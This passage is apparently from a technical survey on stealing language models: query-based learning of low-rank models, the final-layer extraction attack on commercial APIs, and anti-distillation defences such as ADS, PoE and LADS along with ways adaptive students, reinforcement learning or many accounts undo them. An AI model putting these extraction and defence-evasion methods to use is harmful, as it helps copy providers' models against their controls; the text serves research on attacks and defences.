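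This attack is specific to parities. Kakade and colleagues looked for one that works on any low-rank model, starting from an algorithm by Angluin that learns finite automata with membership queries. They proved two results:

- If the target returns the exact probability of any future after any history, an attacker can learn any low-rank model over two tokens in polynomial time.
- If the target returns only sampled futures, an attacker can learn a model with any vocabulary, but the time and the number of queries also grow with the inverse of a quantity called the model's fidelity.

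Fidelity is a spectral property of the distribution. Roughly, it is low when the rows needed to produce the others are nearly identical. If the two hidden states in the example emitted "a" with probabilities 0.501 and 0.499, the rank would still be 2, but an attacker would need several hundred thousand samples to tell the states apart.

Kakade and colleagues showed that noisy parities and the hidden Markov models that others had already learned from random samples have high enough fidelity for their method. But some hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity. There was no evidence that these were hard to learn with conditional queries, and whether an efficient method existed for all low-rank models remained an open problem.

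### Liu and Moitra's theorem

Liu and Moitra solved the problem of extracting low-rank language models of any fidelity. Their attacker has conditional query access to an unknown model of rank S, with a vocabulary of O tokens and texts of length T, and chooses an accuracy η. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the attacker's copy is within total variation distance η of the target. The attacker can then generate any number of texts from the copy without further queries.

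The method has four main parts.

1. The attacker estimates the probabilities of the next token after a history by sending that history many times. The attacker stores each estimate and reuses it whenever the same history comes up, so that all the estimates are consistent with a single distribution.
2. For each length, the attacker samples many histories and selects at most S of them whose rows can produce nearly all the others with small weights. Such a selection is called a barycentric spanner.
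3. Since a row has far too many entries to write down, the attacker compares rows on a random sample of futures.
4. To generate text, the copy keeps one weight for each selected history. After each token, it recalculates the weights for the histories selected at the next length.

Small weights matter because large ones amplify errors. In the two-state example, the rows for "aa" and "bb" produce the other two rows with weights between 0 and 1, so if every estimate is off by at most 0.01, the computed rows are too. An attacker who selected "ab" and "ba" instead would have to write the row for "aa" as 1.72 times the row for "ba" minus 0.72 times the row for "ab". The same estimation errors could then produce an error as large as 0.024.

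In the fourth part, errors can also grow from one token to the next. To keep the weights small, the copy has to replace its current estimate with the nearest permitted mixture of the selected rows. Under ordinary distance measures, this replacement can double the estimate's distance from the correct distribution, and 100 doublings would multiply an error by about 10³⁰. Liu and Moitra instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. Under this measure, the replacement never moves the estimate further from any permitted mixture, so the errors add up instead of multiplying.

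Even the first part can take many samples. To guarantee a total error of 0.1 over 100 tokens, the attacker should know each next-token distribution to within 0.001. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that can take about 25 billion samples of the next token after a single history if the probability is spread evenly. It takes far fewer if a few tokens are much more likely than the rest, as they often are in real text.

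A more serious limitation is that real language models do not have low rank in this sense. Two long prompts, one about an airfield and one about a medieval poet, have almost no likely continuations in common. Their rows have large entries in different columns, so neither row helps to produce the other, and the rank keeps growing as the attacker adds prompts.

### Recovering the final layer

For each prompt p, most of a language model's network computes a list of h numbers, g(p). A final layer multiplies g(p) by a matrix W to give each of the l tokens in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax formula converts the logits to probabilities, as in softmax regression.

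In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this structure in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and h = 2,048. The attacker sends 3,000 different prompts and records a list of 100,000 logits for each. At most 2,048 of these lists are independent, and the rest are weighted sums of them. The attacker finds h by counting the independent lists with a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition. The same calculation gives W up to an unknown h × h matrix A, because replacing W with WA and g(p) with A⁻¹g(p) leaves every logit unchanged.

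*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow down A. Before the final layer, a normalisation step places g(p) on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid. By fitting this ellipsoid, the attacker learns how W stretches the sphere, which leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined.

Commercial services did not return all the logits, but some reported the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could raise a few tokens' scores at a time so that the service reported them, and repeat this to reconstruct the full list of logits. For less than $20, the attack recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and showed that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering the final layer of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would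 cost less than $2,000. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the necessary scores harder to obtain.

The attack cheaply recovers part of a commercial model, but W only converts g(p) into token scores. The attack does not recover g, which does almost all the computation that determines the model's output.

### Low rank over longer texts

A language model's final layer limits the rank of a table of logits that covers only the next token. If the table covers longer continuations, the final layer sets no useful limit, and the table's rank could in principle grow exponentially with the length of the continuations. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, measured the rank of such tables in real models.

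An extended logit matrix has a row for each history h and a column for each pair of a future f and a token z. Each entry is the logit of z after the text h followed by f, centred so that the logits average to zero over the vocabulary. A model has logit rank d if this matrix has rank at most d for every choice of histories and futures.

Taking logarithms can greatly reduce the rank. Suppose a history consists of 20 random bits, and the model then repeats them, getting each bit right with probability 0.99. The table of probabilities has rank 2²⁰, or about a million, because every history has its own most likely continuation. But each logit depends only on whether one particular bit of the history matches the next token, so twenty numbers describing the history are enough to calculate all the logits, and the logit rank is 20.

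Golowich and colleagues examined OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, which have roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia and kept the 50 most likely tokens after each future. They repeated the measurement on OLMo-1b with scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and general web text.

None of the matrices had exactly low rank. How well a low-rank matrix can approximate them depends on their singular values, which measure how much each successive direction contributes to the matrix. In all the trained models, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^α, with α usually slightly above 0.5. The exponent was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b but about 0.374 for OLMo-1b before any training, so the structure comes from training and not just from the architecture.

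If the exponent α is above 0.5, a fixed rank is enough for any given relative error, however large the matrix becomes, but below 0.5 the necessary rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. An exponent of 0.536 is only just above this threshold, so for a very large matrix the relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/r^0.036, where r is the rank. Halving the error would take more than 200 million times the rank. Golowich and colleagues also found that α tended to fall slightly as they added histories and futures. They expect the pattern to continue for much larger matrices, but a small further decline would take α below 0.5.

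The approximation is still good enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues expressed a prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for 40,000 other histories, whose tokens they shuffled into nonsense. They queried OLMo-1b only on these nonsense histories, combined the logits with the same weights, and generated 15 tokens at a time. Most of the continuations clearly used information from the original prompt. On average, the method's predictions were closer to OLMo-1b's than the model's own predictions were when it was given only the last five tokens.

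A filter that looks for forbidden prompts could miss queries like these. But calculating the weights required queries that contained the original prompt. Golowich and colleagues suggest that an attacker could calculate the weights with a different model, because the relationships between rows were similar across all the trained models, but they did not test this.

### Learning a model from its logits

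A model with exact logit rank d has an equivalent form in which a list of d numbers summarises the text so far. Each new token multiplies the list by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, and another matrix turns the list into logits. Golowich and colleagues proved that an attacker who can query the logits after any history can learn such a model to within total variation distance ε on average. The number of queries is polynomial in d, T, 1/ε and the vocabulary size.

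The exact form can be large. With d = 500 and 100,000 tokens, its matrices for a single position contain 25 billion numbers, while OLMo-1b has about one billion parameters.

Their next paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), extends the guarantee to models whose logit matrix is only close to one of rank d. The kind of access makes a large difference:

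| Target | Access | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank | Random texts | Hard in the worst case, if noisy parities are hard |
| Low rank | Sampled continuations | Polynomial |
| Low logit rank | Random texts | Hard even for d = 2, under the same assumption |
| Low logit rank | Logits | Polynomial |
| Approximately low logit rank | Logits | Polynomial, if the approximation is close enough |

Liu and Moitra's method for sampled continuations does not carry over to models with low logit rank, because very unlikely tokens can matter there. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens whose logits are 40 and 0 after one history, and 40 and 20 after another. The second token has a probability of less than one in 100 million in both cases, so an attacker could sample for a long time without seeing a difference. But if the copy has to multiply these rows of logits by 1/40, the second token's probability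 becomes 27% in the first case and 38% in the second.

The new method therefore reads the logits directly and chooses which futures to compare as it runs. It builds a provisional copy and tests it on texts sampled from the target. If the copy fails on some future, the attacker adds that future to the comparison and starts again. A failure means the future depends on a direction the attacker had not yet measured. There are only d directions, so each position produces at most about d failures, ignoring logarithms. A linear program recalculates all the weights at each token and keeps them between −2 and 2, which stops errors from growing exponentially.

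Allowing for approximation is harder with queries than with random examples, because an attacker may query strange texts on which the low-rank approximation fails. In the new method, every query joins the beginning of one sampled text to a stretch from another and adds at most two arbitrary tokens, so the approximation only has to hold on average for texts of this kind. The theorem also gives a weak version of Kushilevitz and Mansour's result on learning functions from their parities.

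### Polynomial and affordable

The method's parameter settings illustrate how expensive a polynomial number of queries can be. To select histories at one position, it samples about (N/η)² of them, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of futures under comparison, which is at least the size of the vocabulary, and η is a tolerance no larger than ε/(3T²). Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the texts are only T = 100 tokens long, and the attacker accepts an error of ε = 0.1. Then η is at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, and the attacker needs at least

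(100,000 / 0.0000033)² ≈ 9 × 10²⁰

histories. At $0.0001 each, they would cost about $90 quadrillion, which is several hundred times the world's annual economic output. Doubling the length of the texts would multiply this by at least 16. The growth is polynomial, but the attack is impossible in practice.

This figure comes from settings that make the proof work, so a practical attack might need far fewer queries. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes children's stories. A copy of rank 4,000 produced readable sentences that did not always make sense, such as one in which a baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

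The guarantee also assumes a much better approximation than anyone has measured. As the rank d grows, the average error in the logits must fall at least as fast as 1/d^C, where C is a sufficiently large constant. For OLMo2-1b, with histories and futures of at most 20 tokens, the error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1 for ranks between 5 and 500. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times as large. Golowich and colleagues describe their assumption as matching the measurements apart from the exponent. Because the exponent determines whether the theorem applies, the theorem does not guarantee a useful copy of even this small model.

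Extracting a frontier model this way is even further from being demonstrated. The largest model measured has seven billion parameters, and the texts were at most a few dozen words long. Commercial users send documents of many thousands of words, and no one has shown that the same pattern holds at that length. The attacker would also need accurate logits for the whole vocabulary, which providers have had a reason to restrict since the attack on the final layer.

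Withholding the logits does not guarantee that a model is safe. As with decision trees, the hardness result covers only the hardest models in the class. None of these theorems gives a minimum number of queries for an attacker who trains a student model on the target's answers.

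## Language models that alter their outputs to hinder distillation

The simplest way to copy a language model is distillation, which trains another model (the student) on the answers of the original (the teacher) and assumes nothing about rank. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and fine-tunes the student on the resulting pairs.

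The most useful part of an answer is often the reasoning that leads to it. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The model solved 3% of the problems after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on reasoning text from three commercial models.

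Customers also want to see the reasoning, so a provider may prefer to make it less useful for training students rather than hide it. In 2025, Yash Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling (ADS) for this purpose. Before the teacher draws each token, ADS raises the probability of tokens likely to harm the performance of a student trained on them. Since the provider doesn't know the attacker's student, it estimates this harm with a small model of its own, the proxy student.

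To find the harmful tokens, the provider shifts the proxy's parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at maths. If the worsened proxy gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy, training on that token would also make a student worse at maths. A setting λ controls how strongly ADS favours such tokens. According to Libon and colleagues, ADS can reduce a student's accuracy by about 40% if the provider accepts a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy.

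That figure applies only to a student that trains once on everything it receives, but resistance to extraction would have to hold against every efficient learner.

### The Distillation Game

Allouah and colleagues treat the defence as a game between a teacher and a student who responds to it. For a prompt x and an output y, the game involves three distributions:

- P(y|x) is the original teacher.
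- R(y|x) is the released teacher, which customers and attackers query.
- S(y|x) is the student's effective training distribution. An attacker who drops some outputs or gives others more weight changes S without changing R.

Each player has a budget, measured in KL divergence, which Liu and Moitra also used. The teacher's fidelity budget limits the average divergence of R from P, so that customers still get good answers. The student's adaptation budget limits the average divergence of S from R. A student with a budget of zero is passive and trains on the outputs as released. A student with a finite budget cannot give weight to an output that the teacher never releases.

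A value function v(x, y) states how much training on an output would help the student. The teacher chooses R to minimise, and the student then chooses S to maximise, the average value of the training data:

min over R, max over S, of the average of v(x, y),

where x comes from a fixed distribution of prompts and y from S.

If one side stays fixed, the other has a simple best response:

- The student uses S(y|x) proportional to R(y|x) · e^(ηv(x,y)).
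- The teacher uses R(y|x) proportional to P(y|x) · e^(−λv(x,y)).

The constants η and λ are as large as the budgets allow. The exponential form is optimal because, for any S, the average value minus 1/η times the divergence of S from R equals a constant minus 1/η times the divergence of S from the distribution in the student's formula. A divergence is never negative, so no choice of S does better than that distribution.

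The choice of v determines the defence. If v estimates how far one training step on y would improve the proxy, the teacher's formula gives the rule that ADS approximates. Allouah and colleagues also propose a cheaper value, the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's and the proxy's probabilities for y. The formula then becomes

R(y|x) proportional to P(y|x)^(1−λ) · Q(y|x)^λ,

where Q is the proxy. They call this defence Product-of-Experts (PoE). It makes the teacher write a little more like the weaker model.

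### An example with three outputs

Suppose a teacher can answer a maths problem in three ways, with the values and probabilities below. Both players use a constant of ln 2, so the teacher halves an output's weight for each point of value and the student doubles it. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

| Output | Value | Original teacher | Released teacher | Student's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
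| Full solution | 2 | 0.500 | 0.263 | 0.500 |
| Sketch | 1 | 0.300 | 0.316 | 0.300 |
| Bare answer | 0 | 0.200 | 0.421 | 0.200 |
| Average value | | 1.30 | 0.84 | 1.30 |

The defence lowers the average value from 1.30 to 0.84 against a passive student. An adaptive student restores the original distribution exactly, using slightly less divergence (0.157) than the teacher did (0.161).

The defence still lowers the adaptive student's average to 1.30, from the 1.70 it could have reached with the same budget and an undefended teacher. Planning ahead would hardly help the teacher. The best distribution to release against a student with this budget gives the full solution a probability of about 0.24 and the sketch 0.37, which reduces the student's average only to 1.29.

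### Passive and adaptive students

Allouah and colleagues tested both defences on GSM8K and on MATH, a collection of harder competition problems. The teacher had seven billion parameters. The proxy and the student had about three billion each but came from different model families. The adaptive student estimated how much each piece of reasoning would improve its performance on held-out problems, and gave exponentially more weight to pieces with higher estimates.

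| Problems | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57.2% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82.1% | 34.3% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 81.6% | 39.3% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH | ADS | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH | PoE | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

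Against ADS, reweighting raised the student's accuracy by about 50% in relative terms on both sets of problems. Against PoE, the gain was 26% on GSM8K and 44% on MATH. Reweighting made almost no difference when the teacher was undefended, so the gains come from undoing the defence rather than from a better training method in general.

The GSM8K results are more convincing than those on MATH, where even the undefended teacher's reasoning helped little. A student trained only on MATH questions and answers reached 11%, so most differences there are a few percentage points and varied considerably between runs.

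Some of the defended text was obviously damaged. One ADS solution began sensibly and then repeated the word "raiding" over and over. Allouah and colleagues removed texts with long repetitions or characters from the wrong script, but a passive student trained on the remaining texts recovered much less than the adaptive student, which trained on everything.

### Reweighting and other kinds of learning

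The adaptive student did not choose its prompts, send extra queries or rewrite any text. Allouah and colleagues therefore call the leakage they measured a lower bound, since an attacker with more options could also reweight the same outputs. This bound limits how much protection a provider can claim, because at least one learner gets that much out of the defended teacher. Unlike a lower bound on queries, it doesn't guarantee the provider any protection.

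Solving the game exactly would not give a guarantee either, because the maximum covers only distributions over released outputs, not learning algorithms. Two attackers can learn very different things from the same training distribution. For instance, a passive learner that averaged its examples succeeded against randomised linear classifiers where active learners had failed.

The value function also scores each output separately, although outputs can be informative in combination. For example, it would rate both inputs as useless in the pairs that expose a parity function, and a teacher that relied on those scores would leave their outputs unaltered.

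The value v is also only an estimate, based on one student at one stage of training. No theorem links a low average v to a high error in the finished copy. A certificate of resistance would require maximising the copy's accuracy over every efficient way of choosing prompts and using the answers. Nobody has analysed that game for a language model.

### Different students, different results

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested the same defences against several extraction methods. Each attack made 1,000 queries to a teacher with 72 billion parameters, and the student had seven billion. The tests included three defences that alter text: ADS; DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer; and a method that rewrites the teacher's reasoning after generation. The table gives the student's average accuracy on six standard tests.

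| Extraction method | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD: trains directly on the answers | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS: also generates follow-up questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA: learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

ADS lowered the student's score by 3.5 percentage points with QEDKS and by less than one with SeqKD, but the score rose slightly with SODA. Even with the defence, QEDKS produced a better student than the other two methods did without it. A provider that tested ADS only against QEDKS would overestimate its effect on the other two.

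Liu and colleagues give no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise. The tests may also be weak evidence about extraction. In a separate experiment with another pair of models, the student trained with SeqKD scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000, so most of its ability probably came from its earlier training, which a defence can't undo.

Any training the attacker does after distillation also matters. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) took students trained on ADS text and trained them further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely. This takes computing time but no more queries to the teacher.

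When the defence reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% or 30%, the students almost caught up with one trained on undefended text. They also did better than a student that had skipped distillation, so the defended text was still worth collecting. Only a defence that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 86% did the students lasting harm, and few customers would pay for such a teacher. The student had half a billion parameters and worked only on maths, so the result may not carry over to larger models or other tasks.

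Libon and colleagues found that conclusions about ADS also depend on what the attacker is allowed to do while collecting answers. They describe an attacker by the number of queries, the number of different prompts and the features of the API. The distinction between queries and prompts matters because an attacker with few good prompts can still send each one several times. ADS looked effective against an attacker who sent each prompt once and used the text unchanged, but simple text processing and a larger query budget removed much of the effect.

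### What a provider can gain

ADS and PoE still reduced what adaptive students learned. On GSM8K, ADS lowered both the adaptive student's and the teacher's scores by about five points, while PoE lowered the student's by about seven and the teacher's by about six. An attacker who wants to recover the loss has to pay for extra queries or computing time, and reinforcement learning can be expensive for a large model. A provider that mainly wants to delay a competitor might find these defenses worthwhile.

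The defence also affects customers, who get more wrong answers and may have to ask again, as they would with a classifier that flips its labels at random. The provider has to run a second model for every token and adjust the defence to that model. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the proxy in ADS with a model half its size and kept the same setting, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82% to 21%, but a weaker setting restored it.

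Judging a defence by accuracy alone can hide a loss of quality. One published method of rewriting reasoning reportedly cut a student's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher's rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues found that the median explanation in the released data had shrunk from 240 words to two, so customers still get an answer but can no longer check the reasoning behind it. Javaheri and colleagues consider this conflict between hindering distillation and keeping responses useful unavoidable for defences that treat every response alike. A researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as an attacker who wants to train on it.

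### Sharing randomness between accounts

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, try to avoid the conflict by leaving the teacher's probabilities unchanged. Their defence, LADS, changes only the source of the random numbers that the teacher uses to draw its answers:

1. A secret rule sorts prompts into buckets by meaning.
2. For each account, the server counts how many prompts have fallen into each bucket.
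3. A keyed pseudorandom function turns the bucket and the count into the random numbers for the next answer.

An account never gets the same random numbers twice, so its answers are indistinguishable from ordinary samples. But any two accounts get the same random numbers for their third prompt in a given bucket, and if those prompts are identical, so are the answers. If 50 accounts each ask the same question 20 times, they receive at most 20 different answers in total instead of up to 1,000.

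In this special case the defence works against every learner, because the other 49 accounts add no information. It has no effect on an attacker with a single account, who still gets 20 independent answers. The protection therefore depends on how many queries the provider allows each account. An attacker whose accounts send different prompts also learns something new from each answer, even if the random numbers are the same.

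Diao and colleagues prove upper bounds on the generalisation gap, the largest difference between any student's average error on the collected data and its expected error on new data. With K accounts making T queries each, the bound for ordinary sampling is of order 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of LADS, which has no prompts, the bound rises to order 1/√T, about seven times larger for 50 accounts. A looser upper bound does not prove that every student does worse. Diao and colleagues reply that such bounds are known to be tight up to constants, but this tightness concerns the worst-case gap, not the best learning method for a particular teacher.

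With prompts, the guarantee is of order 1/√(NT) plus a bias, where N is the number of buckets the attacker's task involves. This is weaker than the guarantee for ordinary sampling only if N is much smaller than the number of accounts. The experiments with language models used at least 7,500 buckets and ten versions of each question, so they were probably outside the range where the theorem predicts an effect.

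LADS nevertheless reduced what the students learned:

| Test | Student | Before distillation | Ordinary sampling | LADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

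The students kept between 56% and 81% of the improvement they would otherwise have gained from distillation. In a test with image generators and 50 accounts, sharing all the randomness badly degraded the student's images, raising their distance from real images on a standard scale from 8.5 to 29.8. When the accounts shared only 70% of the randomness and the server chose the right bucket 70% of the time, the distance was 9.2, so almost no protection remained.

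The defence is called lossless on the assumption that each honest customer has one account. A company or research group that sends similar prompts from many accounts would get less varied answers, and Diao and colleagues suggest that providers offer such customers separate access. The defence also depends on the attacker spreading a narrow task over many accounts and not knowing the buckets. An attacker who worked them out could send similar prompts from the same account, or reword them so that they fell into different buckets. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of doing this does not formally guarantee security. Their experiments test random errors in sorting prompts, but not errors that an attacker causes on purpose.

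## What a certificate of resistance would have to prove

A certificate of resistance would be a proof that no attacker within stated limits can extract a model within a stated query budget. Besides the budget and the confidence level, the proof would have to specify which functions an attacker may submit as copies, the distribution of inputs, the kind of answer the model returns, the maximum error at which a copy counts as theft, and the attacker's computing time, existing data and number of accounts.

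Earlier examples show how a bound lapses when one of the last six is wrong:

| What changes | Protection before the change | Protection after it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the attacker may leave the circle that holds all real inputs | About 1,000 labels to find a line in the plane | 42 labels |
| Answers: exact scores instead of labels | 842 labels for a 64-feature linear classifier | 65 scores |
| Error: one wrong input in a million is acceptable | About a million queries for a single-point function of 20 features | None |
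| Computing: no limit | No feasible attack on a function with a secret AES key | 138 one-bit answers |
| Prior data: five real inputs, when half of all real inputs are the secret one | About 10³⁸ queries for a single-point function of 128 features | Five queries, with 97% probability |
| Accounts: 50 instead of one | 20 answers to the same question | Up to 1,000 answers |

### A guarantee for one kind of attacker

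A proof can build in the limit on copies by assuming that the attacker learns in a particular way, which makes the limit easy to overlook. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) studies services that predict costs and return the decision with the lowest predicted cost, without revealing the costs. For example, a video app might predict how much each video would bore a user and then choose which ones to show. An ordinary label-only classifier is a special case in which the decision is which class to choose.

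How much the decisions reveal depends on the rules for making them. If the app can show any number of videos, it shows every one with a negative predicted cost. Predicted costs of (−1, −1) and (−100, −1) then lead to the same decision, although the two vectors are 44 degrees apart. If screen space is limited, showing one video can mean leaving out another. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the decisions for all possible inputs then determine a linear prediction model up to a single positive factor.

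One measure of theft is the angle between the copy's predicted costs and the target's. When an app can show any number of videos, a copy can be far off by this measure and still make all the same decisions as the app. A certificate that guaranteed a large angle would therefore not protect the service.

The defence changes decisions at random, but only when the predicted costs are close to the boundary between two decisions. The loss to customers grows at most in proportion to the width of this zone. A theorem also gives a lower bound on the attacker's expected error, and this bound never falls as the zone widens. The proof covers only attackers whose copies treat the defended answers as optimal decisions on typical inputs, so it doesn't cover an attacker who expects some wrong answers and could accept a few mismatches. Averaging over random inputs got around an earlier defence that also concentrated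 its errors near the boundary, and the theorem doesn't rule out a similar attack here.

### Everything the interface offers

For a language model, every feature of the API affects the kind of answer a query can get. Libon and colleagues give the example of prefill, which lets customers write the opening words of the model's reply. DeepSeek supports prefill, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A proof that assumed no prefill would no longer apply if the provider added it.

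A certificate also cannot safely assume that hiding a model's reasoning protects it from extraction. Javaheri and colleagues improved the reasoning of their student models with data that is easy to get from current APIs, and the gains matched those from more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden reasoning. A certificate that relies on the reasoning being hidden would have to prove that attackers cannot approximately reconstruct it from what remains visible.

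Tests against a weak attacker cannot replace such a proof. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates defences against an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on the unedited answers. It describes the results as a lower bound on a defence's effectiveness, but they are an upper bound, since attackers with more options can only do better. Failing this test is strong evidence against a defence, but passing it is only weak evidence that the defence would resist other attackers.

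### Data the attacker already has

In practice, the data an attacker already has may matter more than the choice of queries. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Avital Shafran and colleagues began with a simple attacker who queries the target with a random part of the target's own training data and trains a model on the answers. One target classified small photographs (CIFAR-10), and the other judged how two sentences relate (MNLI).

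| Share of the training data | Copy's accuracy, photographs | Copy's accuracy, sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| Target itself | 95.5% | 83.6% |

The attacker then added queries from other sources, such as unrelated photographs. These extra queries improved accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 data, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half the data.

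The extra queries helped only because answers about unrealistic inputs revealed something about realistic ones. When Shafran and colleagues modified the target models to give false but consistent answers to inputs the models classified with low confidence, the copies became less accurate, and some were worse than copies made from the real data alone. The effect was weaker for some text queries, which resembled the real sentences. An attacker without data can't easily avoid the false answers, because only about one random image in ten million counts as realistic for the CIFAR-10 models.

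When the attacker had enough real data, the target model was useful mainly for labelling it. Copies trained on the target's labels, its probabilities or the true labels were almost equally accurate. Shafran and colleagues estimate that commercial labelling of CIFAR-10 would cost $2,000 to $2,400. An attack using only synthetic inputs needed 20 million queries, which would cost $2,000 at Amazon's old price, so it would save the attacker little or nothing.

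Public image generators make it hard for a provider to justify a certificate that covers only attackers without data. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) used a Stable Diffusion model to produce images resembling the target's data. Their copies performed about as well as those from earlier attacks without real data, but needed roughly a hundredth of the queries. A certificate would have to count such generators among the attacker's resources.

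### The usefulness constraint

Shafran and colleagues observe that any defence that stops an attacker who sends only realistic inputs must also make the model less useful. Learning theory quantifies this constraint.

Suppose a defended service always returns the target's own label for inputs of the kind customers send, but may respond to other inputs in any way. An attacker draws m realistic inputs, collects the answers, and searches the model class for a function that matches all of them. A passive learner receives the same kind of labelled examples, so the passive sample bound applies. Up to constants, m = (d/ε) · ln(1/ε) is enough for an error of ε, where d is the VC dimension. No certificate for this service can establish that such an attacker needs more answers than this.

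For a linear classifier with d = 64 and an error of ε = 0.01 on real inputs, the formula d ln(1/ε)/ε gives 64 × 4.605/0.01, or about 29,500 answers, which would cost $2.95 at Amazon's old price. Hanneke's learner removes the logarithm and reduces the figure to about 6,400. The formula with explicit constants in *Private Everlasting Prediction* gives about 369,000 answers, or $37. A certificate of resistance to a million queries would therefore be false, however the defence handled unusual inputs.

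A provider might try to escape the cap by giving customers a few wrong answers. Suppose it answers wrongly on a share α of the attacker's m inputs, and may choose which ones. The attacker looks for the function in the class that disagrees with the fewest answers. The target itself disagrees with αm of them, so the best function disagrees with at most αm too. The two functions can differ only on inputs where at least one of them disagrees with the provider's answer, so they differ on at most 2αm inputs. With enough examples, the share of all real inputs on which they differ is at most slightly above 2α. If customers get wrong answers 1% of the time, the attacker can get a copy that differs from the target on about 2% of inputs or less. This agrees with the result of Wang and colleagues that shifting a linear classifier's boundary gives protection of the same order as the loss to customers.

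A defence can exceed the cap if the attacker cannot efficiently search the class for a matching function. For pseudorandom functions, no efficient search exists under standard assumptions. For linear classifiers with accurate answers, linear programming finds a match quickly, so the cap also applies to attackers with ordinary computers. If some answers are wrong, finding the linear classifier with the fewest mismatches is NP-hard in general. But that result concerns worst-case data sets, so a provider would still have to show that its own customers' inputs are hard in this way.

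### Denying the attacker enough answers

The other way past the cap is to refuse to answer. Monitoring the content of queries doesn't help, because the attacker's inputs follow the same distribution as a customer's. (Under an assumption about noisy parities, Karchmer's theorem extends this difficulty to some attackers who choose their queries.) The provider can only limit the number of answers, and the limit has to be low enough to prevent extraction. A shop that checks 1,000 payments a day would receive 29,500 labels within a month of ordinary use.

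A per-account query limit doesn't limit an attacker who can use several accounts. If each account may receive 1,000 answers, an attacker who needs 30,000 can get them through 30 accounts. The accounts need not be fake, since 30 honest customers could pool the answers they already have and train a copy without sending more queries. Libon and colleagues report OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek routed queries through third parties to avoid detection. The query budget in a certificate therefore has to cover all accounts whose answers could reach the same attacker. To enforce it, the provider would need reliable identity checks and some way to stop customers from sharing answers, which learning theory can't provide.

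For large neural networks, the cap is too high to be informative. Their VC dimension can be in the millions, which puts the cap at hundreds of millions of answers when ε = 0.01. A cap that high doesn't rule out a certificate with a large budget, but a provider would still need a lower bound to prove one.

### Counting the bits in each answer

One general lower bound comes from information theory. If a secret has K equally likely values and each answer reveals at most I bits about it, an attacker who identifies the secret with failure probability at most δ needs at least

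((1 − δ) · log₂K − 1) / I

answers. Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, derive this version from Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the remaining uncertainty. They also give a shorter formula, log(1/δ)/I, which fails in simple cases. For example, one reliable yes-or-no answer can settle a yes-or-no secret, however small δ is.

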